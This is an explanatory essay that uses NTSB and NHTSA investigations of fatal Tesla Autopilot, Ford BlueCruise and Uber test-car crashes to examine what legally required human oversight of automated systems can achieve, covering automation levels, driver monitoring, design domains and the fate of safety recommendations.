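# What Fatal Driver-Assistance Crashes Show About Legally Required Human Oversight of AI

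## What a supervising driver must do, and who investigates a crash

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle in front, but someone in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when the system gets something wrong. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that a survey of nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, found lane centering, the feature that turns cruise control into Level 2, on 54% of their 2023 models. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's first investigation of a fatal crash in partial automation concerned a collision near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and it has investigated several more since.

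These crashes matter beyond the car industry because AI laws increasingly rely on the same arrangement, in which software acts and a person stands by to correct it. Crash files can help show what that person can actually do when the software fails. A recent car may record its speed, its braking and sometimes the direction of the driver's gaze several times a second for the last few seconds before impact. Investigators can compare those records with what was visible from the driver's seat. There is usually no comparable record when a bank clerk approves a bad automated credit decision.

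### Who does what in the car

The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1, the system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. At Level 2, it handles both, and the human must stay fully engaged in driving. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over while the car stays within its limits, and at Level 5 there are no such limits.

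The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3 and above, the regulator calls the technology an automated driving system, meaning it can do the whole driving task in at least some conditions. Below Level 3, the human is driving, even if it doesn't feel that way. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart for general readers, puts this most bluntly: "You must constantly supervise these support features". The level describes the features running at a given moment, not the car, so the same vehicle can be at Level 2 on the highway and at Level 0 ten minutes later.

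Ford's BlueCruise is a typical Level 2 system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for slower traffic, with lane centering, which steers. The supervising driver must do everything else, including noticing what the system misses. This is hard because a Level 2 car cannot warn the driver about an object it has not detected, so the first sign of a failure may be that the car does not slow down. The NTSB describes the driver's main role in such a car as an "automation monitor" who must be ready at any moment.

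Automatic emergency braking is separate from lane and speed control, though people easily confuse them. Lane and speed control work continuously, while emergency braking brakes hard only when a collision looks likely and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. SAE International excludes it from its automation levels, reasoning that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

The two functions also respond to different things. The NTSB found that adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph if the sensors have never detected that vehicle moving. Ford designed it this way because a sensor can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking for no reason on a highway endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking has no such speed cutoff, but it requires high confidence from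 camera and radar combined. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. A driver could also switch emergency braking off and leave BlueCruise running. So neither function could be counted on to respond to a stopped car in a fast lane at night.

### Where the system works, and how the car checks on the driver

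Every driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for. These can include road type, speed, weather, light and lane markings. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the then NTSB chairman's testimony to a US Senate committee, gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Tesla described this Level 2 system as suitable for divided highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and unsuitable for city streets, sharp bends or weather with poor visibility.

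Yet the software let drivers turn Autopilot on wherever it could find adequate lane markings. Tesla argued that such design limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where the system is safe to use. There is some logic to that, since a driver responsible for the whole drive is also responsible for choosing the road. But the car often has better information than the driver about whether a road falls within the system's design limits. Sumwalt pointed out that Level 2 cars can already work out their location and the type of road, so a manufacturer could prevent the system from being used outside those limits. Ford restricted hands-free BlueCruise to certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, but it set no road-type restriction on the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

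A driver monitoring system infers whether the driver is paying attention and issues alerts if they don't seem to be. The older kind measures the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel and displays a warning if it detects none for some time (15 seconds in Ford's hands-on mode). Sumwalt called this a misleading measure of engagement, since it detects only the driver's hands and driving is mostly visual. Drivers can also trick the system, and tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, include hanging a weight on the steering wheel.

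The newer kind of driver monitoring uses a camera that faces the driver and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. Ford's version treats a driver who looks away for more than five seconds straight as distracted. It then issues a visual warning, a chime or both, adds a vibration if the driver still does not look up, and then slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. The NTSB considers a camera combined with steering-force sensing better than steering-force sensing alone. But the camera detects where the driver is looking, which is not the same as attention, and Ford did not design its system to recognise a drowsy or drunk driver.

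### The test car and its operator

To a bystander, a test car with an automated driving system can look much like a car with driver assistance, because the person at the wheel is not steering. But the test car's developers intend the system to do all of the driving eventually, and the operator is there because the system cannot yet do so reliably. NHTSA classes such a prototype as an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator is aboard.

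A private driver chooses whether and when to switch on a Level 2 system. An operator also has an employer, who requires the operator to use the system, sets the terms, and can check whether the operator is watching the road. The operator is therefore closer than the private driver to the people who will oversee AI systems as the law requires, most of whom will be employees. This arrangement also makes it harder to say who is in charge. In the United States, NHTSA has traditionally regulated vehicles and the states have regulated drivers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Sumwalt told the senators that this split may not suit test vehicles, because it may be unclear whether the car is controlled by the computer, the operator, or both.

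### One crash, several inquiries

Suppose a car with lane and speed control switched on hits a stalled van at night while the car's driver is reading the navigation screen, and the van's driver dies. Several bodies may investigate the crash, and they will ask different questions.

The NTSB would investigate why the crash happened. It would state a probable cause, often with contributing factors, and then make recommendations. It might name the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the car's failure to detect the van as a contributing factor. Under federal regulations, the board's investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, though to most readers its findings look like a ranking of blame. A statute also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, and courts apply this strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On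 It* describes a case in which the court struck the report even though one side argued that it was relying only on the factual findings.

The NTSB also cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. In 2017 it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that cars should record about their automated controls, and it asked NHTSA to use those definitions. In 2026 the NTSB closed those recommendations as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them with new ones. It had also asked NHTSA for a way to verify that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans for one and would use its powers if a pattern of defects emerged. Sumwalt called this approach reactive and misguided.

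NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards, demands information from manufacturers and oversees recalls. In the case of the stalled van, it would investigate whether that model of car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It can order changes to thousands of vehicles without deciding whether this driver did anything wrong.

Since 2021 the agency has also collected crash reports from manufacturers. The current order covers a Level 2 crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports up to December 2025, with 2,439 incidents, but its cars notify the company of crashes automatically and many other manufacturers' cars do not. NHTSA also cautions on the web page that carries the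 data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that the counts are not adjusted for how many cars a company has on the road or how far they drive.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its design domain, and the narrative of the crash. The last two would be the most useful for working out what the driver could have done. Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into this problem in November 2026 in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The filings listed Autopilot or FSD (Full Self-Driving), Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, as engaged in three more fatal crashes, but redactions limited what the public could learn from them. For AI law, a handful of full investigations is more useful than thousands of these entries.

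Courts examine the crash to decide liability or guilt. If the family of the van's driver brings a product liability suit, the main issue is whether a defect in the car's design or warnings caused the death and, if so, what the manufacturer owes. The family may also sue the car's driver, and in many states the jury can divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer by percentage. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver committed a crime, and the car's design matters only as far as it bears on the driver's guilt. Many prosecutions end in a plea, so there may be no trial at which anyone examines how many seconds the driver had to react.

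A recall, a verdict against the manufacturer and a conviction of the driver can therefore all follow from one crash without contradicting each other, but none of them can simply be taken as the answer to the question about control.

### Duty, means and ability

In laws on AI, human oversight means roughly that a person watches a system in use, understands it well enough to spot trouble, and can overrule it or shut it down. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. The term covers a duty to intervene, the means to do so and the practical ability to do so, but an overseer can have one of these without the others.

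The duty exists when a law, an employer or a set of instructions makes intervention someone's job, whether or not that person does it. SAE International defines the driver's role by what the system is designed to require of the driver, so someone who has stopped watching the road "still has the role of driver". A single sentence can create the duty, as in Ford's owner's manual, which makes drivers responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The duty stays the same even if the task is harder than the manual suggests.

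The means of supervision are controls and information. A driver supervising a Level 2 car has a brake pedal and a steering wheel, while many people who oversee software can't count on having comparable controls. The driver's information is less complete. The Mach-E manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but it did not say that the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so an owner who read the whole manual could still not have known when to be most careful.

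Practical ability means that a person could have noticed the failure, understood it and acted in the time left. A working brake doesn't help if the hazard comes into view half a second before impact. Measuring the time available is easier than deciding what kind of driver to assume. In its 2026 report, the NTSB used the standard of an attentive driver and concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. The same report cites decades of research showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. These findings can both be true, because an attentive driver could have reacted, but people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention.

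Whether the driver or the arrangement is to blame for such a lapse depends partly on the kind of lapse. The NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as a wandering mind, from deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching videos. The case for blaming the driver is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because an instruction to pay attention does little to prevent a mind from wandering.

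## The Autopilot crashes in Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

Between 2016 and 2019, three Tesla drivers died with Autopilot engaged in crashes that the NTSB investigated. None of them braked or steered before impact, and none of their cars warned them about the obstacle. But the crashes differed a good deal in how much time the driver had to react and in the evidence of what the driver was doing, so the case against the driver is much stronger in some than in others.

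### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the 40-year-old driver. The road was dry and the sun was behind the car.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet away once the car came over a slight rise. A car at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds. The board concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

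The 10.4 seconds is an upper limit, though, because it includes time when the truck was in view but still in its turn lane, where it posed no danger. A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began to turn, so the Tesla's driver had less than ten seconds in which the truck was crossing the road. Still, the witness watched the Tesla for several seconds and thought its driver would need to slow down.

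None of the car's systems detected the truck, including Autosteer (Autopilot's lane centering feature), cruise control, collision warning and emergency braking. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. This was normal at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking was designed for such crashes in cars up to the 2016 model year.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. Seven times, the display showed a message to hold the wheel, and six of those times the car then sounded a chime. The warnings never reached the second, louder chime. He had probably learned to touch the wheel when warned and then let go again. The software allowed him to repeat this indefinitely, and above 45 mph it waited between one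 and five minutes before the first message. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it permitted the car driver's "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

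Investigators could not establish why the driver was inattentive. His phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination, and his phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash. Because nobody knows what he was doing in the last ten seconds, the finding that he relied too much on Autopilot rests on how he had used it during the trip.

Board member Christopher Hart added a statement, which Sumwalt joined, arguing that Tesla had not adequately considered the human driver. Very few owners read the manual, he wrote, and the name "Autopilot" may lead people to conclude that they need not pay attention. Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is flying, but car buyers have had no such training.

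### Mountain View, March 2018

In Williston another road user created the hazard and the automation missed it. In Mountain View, California, the automation created the hazard itself.

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work on US 101 in a Tesla Model X. At one interchange an exit lane splits off to the left. Between this lane and the main road is a long paved triangle, called a gore, which ends at a concrete barrier. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's own log:

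- Until about 6 seconds before impact, the Tesla followed another car at 64 to 66 mph.
- At 5.9 seconds, 560 feet from the barrier, Autopilot steered left towards the gore. The car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel, then or at any later point.
- At 3.9 seconds and 375 feet, the Tesla was fully inside the gore. It no longer had a car ahead of it, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set.
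- The Tesla hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph.

The right-hand line of the gore had faded. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost track of its lane for a moment or picked up the stronger line on the left. Investigators who drove the route a few days later could see the lines clearly. The car gave no warning that it had lost its lane. It also gave no warning that it was about to crash, because Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking to detect vehicles, and a crash cushion does not look like one.

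The driver therefore had almost six seconds to notice the car leaving its lane, and a clear view of the barrier for about four seconds. Two traffic cones stood in front of the barrier, and a plastic barricade lay across the car's path.

The best evidence that a human could have prevented this crash comes from the same driver. Autopilot had steered him towards the gore before. On 19 March, four days before his death, he sent a friend a message saying that it had almost led him into the median again. The NTSB found two matching events in the car's log, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. (The log contained no GPS positions, so investigators placed these events from his daily routine.)

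He therefore had working controls, enough time and personal experience of this exact failure. It is hard to think of a supervising driver better prepared to catch it, yet he missed it. His safety on that stretch of road depended on catching the error every time it occurred.

He probably missed it because he was playing a game on his phone. Logs from his work phone showed that a strategy game was in the foreground when the car crashed, and the phone's data use in the preceding minutes was consistent with online play. The game had also been active during his commute on each of the four previous days. Investigators could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of deliberate misuse than they had in Williston.

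The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Mountain View crash was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", together with the driver's lack of response. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application", and to overreliance on Autopilot. The board said the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash and had facilitated his complacency.

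The NTSB also blamed California's highway patrol and transportation department for the severity of the Tesla driver's injuries. Another driver had hit the same crash cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph and survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage, and the transportation department had not yet replaced the cushion. The board concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if the cushion had been working.

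### Delray Beach, March 2019

The third crash closely resembled the first. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck came out of a farm's driveway, slowed but did not stop at the stop sign, and crossed the road at about 11 mph. The car went under the trailer, killing its 50-year-old driver.

This time, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the driver switched on Autopilot's cruise control only 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before. The car detected no force on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no alert, because at that speed it waited about 25 seconds before giving one. Tesla told investigators that the camera did not consistently track the truck as it crossed and that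 the camera and radar readings never agreed on an object. Tesla had not designed this car's emergency braking for crossing traffic either.

The hazard was also brief. A security camera at the farm showed another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only after that. At 69 mph, a car covers about 400 feet in four seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which is a weaker claim than that the driver would have avoided the crash. The board gave no figure for how long the truck was recognisable as a threat in the dark.

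There is also little evidence about the driver's state of mind. He was not calling or texting, he had no alcohol or common drugs of abuse in his blood, and he drove this road to work every day. His wife said he had been vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The NTSB inferred from the 7.7 seconds without force on the wheel that he was disengaged, "likely due to overreliance". But the board considers steering force a poor measure of attention, and a driver can rest his hands on the wheel without the car registering it. His failure to brake or steer is better evidence that he was not watching, though it does not show that ten seconds of using Autopilot caused his inattention.

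The board again found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It again listed the design that let the driver disengage from driving as a contributing factor, and it added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

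### Steering force as a measure of attention

In all three cars, Autopilot used the force on the steering wheel to estimate whether the driver was paying attention. The first two crashes show that this is a poor measure of attention. In Williston, the car detected the driver's hands for about 1% of the time that Autopilot was on. In Mountain View, the car detected them for about 66% of the time, and for more than half of the final minute. The Mountain View driver scored far higher on this measure, although he was probably the one who was playing a game.

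The sensor can also miss a driver who is watching the road closely but holding the wheel too lightly to register. The version of Autopilot in the Mountain View car also treated using a turn signal or pressing any button on the steering wheel as a sign of engagement, and restarted its timer.

Hand contact has some value. The Mountain View driver had his hands on the wheel both times he corrected Autopilot's error, and a driver already holding the wheel can presumably turn it sooner. But holding the wheel only makes him readier to act, and a driver who has not seen the barrier has no reason to turn.

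The timing of the alerts made the problem worse. Under the conditions in Mountain View, the car allowed three minutes without detectable force on the steering wheel before its first alert. It had given two visual alerts and one chime earlier in the trip, but it gave none in the last 15 minutes, although the driver's hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

Tesla shortened these intervals after the Williston crash and again after Mountain View. It also made Autopilot lock out drivers who received too many alerts in one trip. By 2020 the first alert came after 60 seconds at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. The NTSB still thought this too slow to prevent most crashes. A car at 90 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds, and NHTSA's defect investigators had found that in most crashes the driver has less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. United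 Nations rules that apply in Europe required a visual alert within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the board that its cars there were designed to comply.

A faster timer would not necessarily have saved these drivers. In Delray Beach the truck was in the road for only about four seconds, so an alert about the driver's hands would have had to come at exactly the right moment. Frequent alerts might, however, keep drivers in the habit of watching, so that they are already looking when something goes wrong. A NHTSA study cited by the NTSB provides some evidence for this, finding that drivers prompted after two seconds of disengagement were more attentive than those prompted after seven. The alert also has to respond to the right thing, which is why the NTSB wanted manufacturers to measure more than hand contact. Some of them turned to cameras, whose weaknesses became clear in two later crashes in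 San Antonio and Philadelphia.

### Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for limited-access highways, which cars can enter and leave only by ramps. Neither of the Florida crashes happened on such a road. The Delray Beach road had 34 side roads and driveways in the surrounding five miles, so trucks routinely crossed it. The Williston driver had also used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road.

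The Williston car's software classed the two-lane road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there. It classed the highway where the crash happened as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. Tesla therefore already used road type to set Autopilot's maximum speed, and after the crash also used it to decide how soon to alert the driver, but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available at all.

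Tesla let drivers decide which roads to use Autopilot on. It told the NTSB that Autopilot "can be safely used on divided and undivided roads" if the driver stays attentive and ready to take over. That may well be true, because an attentive driver using Autopilot on an undivided road has the same brakes and view as any other driver.

Tesla's argument holds only if drivers stay attentive, and the company had not checked whether they did. It collected a large amount of driving data from its cars, but when the NTSB asked for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyer replied that there was no such analysis and that the company's views on the subject were "subjective and anecdotal". The board concluded that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail", because it relied on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know where Autopilot was suitable, even though misuse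 was foreseeable.

The argument for restricting Autopilot by road type is strong for the two Florida crashes, in Williston and Delray Beach. If Autopilot had been unavailable on those roads, the drivers would have had to steer, and people who are steering generally watch the road. They might still have crashed, since both truck drivers pulled out in front of them. A similar restriction might have mattered in Key Largo, Florida, where an Autopilot crash the month after the one in Delray Beach eventually went before a jury.

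But the restriction would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because US 101 is a divided highway with ramps, the sort of road for which Tesla designed Autopilot. Only the faded lane markings fell outside the intended conditions, and the manual also warned about those. A car can identify the type of road from a map, but detecting that lane markings have become unreliable is harder, and the software misjudged the markings in this crash.

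### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued seven recommendations after Williston and nine more after Mountain View. These are the ones that bear most directly on supervision and on the evidence about it:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit automation to the conditions for which it was designed (2017) | Six manufacturers | Five described what they were doing. Tesla had sent no formal reply by 2020, and the NTSB rated its response unacceptable. |
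| Sense the driver's engagement better (2017) | The same six | Five replied acceptably. The NTSB again rated Tesla's response unacceptable. |
| Verify that manufacturers set such limits (2017) | NHTSA | NHTSA declined, and the NTSB rated its response unacceptable in 2018. |
| Define the data that cars should record about automation, and use the definitions for new cars (2017) | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | The department had not replied by 2020. The NTSB closed both recommendations in 2026 as "Unacceptable Action". |
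| Require standard reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on (2017) | NHTSA | NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes from 2021, but its published counts are not adjusted for miles driven. |
| Assess whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse pose an unreasonable risk (2020) | NHTSA | NHTSA opened a large investigation in 2021. |
| Develop performance standards for driver monitoring, then require them in new Level 2 cars (2020) | NHTSA, with SAE International on the standards | In 2026 the NTSB still saw an "urgent need" for US performance requirements. |

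The recommendations about data matter because every number in these three cases depends on what the cars recorded. In Williston, only Tesla had the software to retrieve and interpret the car's log, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the Mountain View investigation, but it still had to reconstruct that crash from Tesla's proprietary log.

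In 2026, after the two Ford crashes, the NTSB called for monitoring standards. It had first told manufacturers nine years earlier that steering force was a poor measure. Most had responded, each in its own way, but the United States still had no common test of whether a monitoring system works.

### NHTSA's investigations and the 2023 recall

After the Williston crash, NHTSA opened a defect inquiry covering 43,781 Tesla cars. It closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, reasoning that Autopilot and the emergency braking had performed as designed.

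The NTSB later criticised this inquiry for stopping too early. NHTSA had described how Tesla monitored drivers but had not evaluated whether the monitoring kept them engaged. It had not measured how often drivers misused Autopilot or analysed the risk of continued use on unsuitable roads. NHTSA's own enforcement guidance said that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to account for a distracted driver who must suddenly take over. By that standard, a design may be unsafe even if the software works as its designers intended.

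The second investigation began in August 2021, after a series of Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles and other vehicles stopped at the scene of an incident. By the time NHTSA closed it in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. It kept 467 of them and set aside the rest, for instance because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Where NHTSA had good enough data to judge how long the hazard had been visible, it found 59 crashes in which the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers braked or steered very late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged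 with automation that they could use almost anywhere.

These numbers make it difficult to dismiss Williston and Mountain View as freak events. They don't measure how often supervision fails, because a driver who takes over in time leaves no crash to review. The Mountain View driver had done that at least twice. But the numbers do show that drivers can fail to react even when a hazard is visible well in advance. Ten seconds is ample time for somebody who is looking at the road, so these drivers evidently were not looking or not taking in what they saw.

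In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The defect, according to the recall, was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the recall to resolve the matter.

The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off. It added checks on the driver when Autosteer was engaged, including when the car was off limited-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would be temporarily suspended from using Autosteer. The NTSB had asked in 2017 for Autosteer to be confined to the roads for which Tesla had designed it, but the update did not do this.

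NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. The agency also questioned why part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and why a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA had not announced a result by late 2025.

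## The Uber test car in Tempe and the prosecution of its operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at work as the car's operator and should have been watching the road. She was unhurt, unlike the drivers in the three Autopilot crashes, who all died. Prosecutors decided that Uber had committed no crime, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to one five years after the crash.

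### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, with a 45 mph speed limit and no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

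The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was traveling at 44 mph. The table is based on the log in that report and in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
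| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
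| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg from first detection until the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and for more than four seconds it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

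The software predicted an object's path from two things, its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and started again. With no history to show that Herzberg was moving, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the car did not slow down for her. (It lost a few mph because it was due to turn right at the next junction.)

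Even a correct classification might not have been enough. Uber had not designed the software to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones.

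### The one-second delay

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over.

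But the software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, so the delay could help only an operator who had already seen the hazard. At 43 mph, a car travels about 60 feet in one second.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though braking hard could have reduced the speed of the impact, and a slower impact is much less likely to kill a pedestrian. The software could no longer prevent the collision with Herzberg, so it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for anyone to act on it. Vasquez had looked up about a second before impact, so she was probably reacting to Herzberg, not the alert, when she turned the wheel.

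The Tesla in Williston gave no warning because none of its systems had detected the truck. The test car in Tempe had tracked Herzberg for over five seconds, but Uber's design delayed the alert until just before impact.

### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. When the radar first detected her, the car was finishing a curve, and drivers on a curve don't usually look for hazards outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her, when she had just entered the left through lane. Police tests indicated that the Volvo could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, so the board calculated that a driver had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

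This calculation probably underestimates the time a driver had to react. It appears to subtract the whole stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the deceleration the police measured, the Volvo would have stopped in about 70 feet, so a driver 243 feet away could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking hard and still stopped short of Herzberg.

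How early Herzberg was visible is less certain. In the video from the car's forward camera, she appears only about two seconds before impact. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, by Vasquez's lawyers Kratter and Morrison, quotes Tempe's police chief, who had seen the footage, as saying that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with either a human or a computer driving. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. In a police test there, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The driving officer knew to look for a pedestrian, so the test shows that nothing hid Herzberg, but not when a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her. The police nevertheless later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No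 Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and keeping her eyes there for the next five seconds. She had looked at that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Records from the streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

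### How Uber had set up the job

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road and the automated driving system, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Operators could drive for up to 10 hours, with breaks.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training as a logger and switched to the solo role less than five months before the crash. An Uber spokesman, in a press report that Kratter and Morrison quote, said the second person had been there for data, not safety. The NTSB disagreed, pointing out that a second person could spot hazards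 and remind the first to pay attention. Having a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder for an operator to spend a third of a trip looking at a phone.

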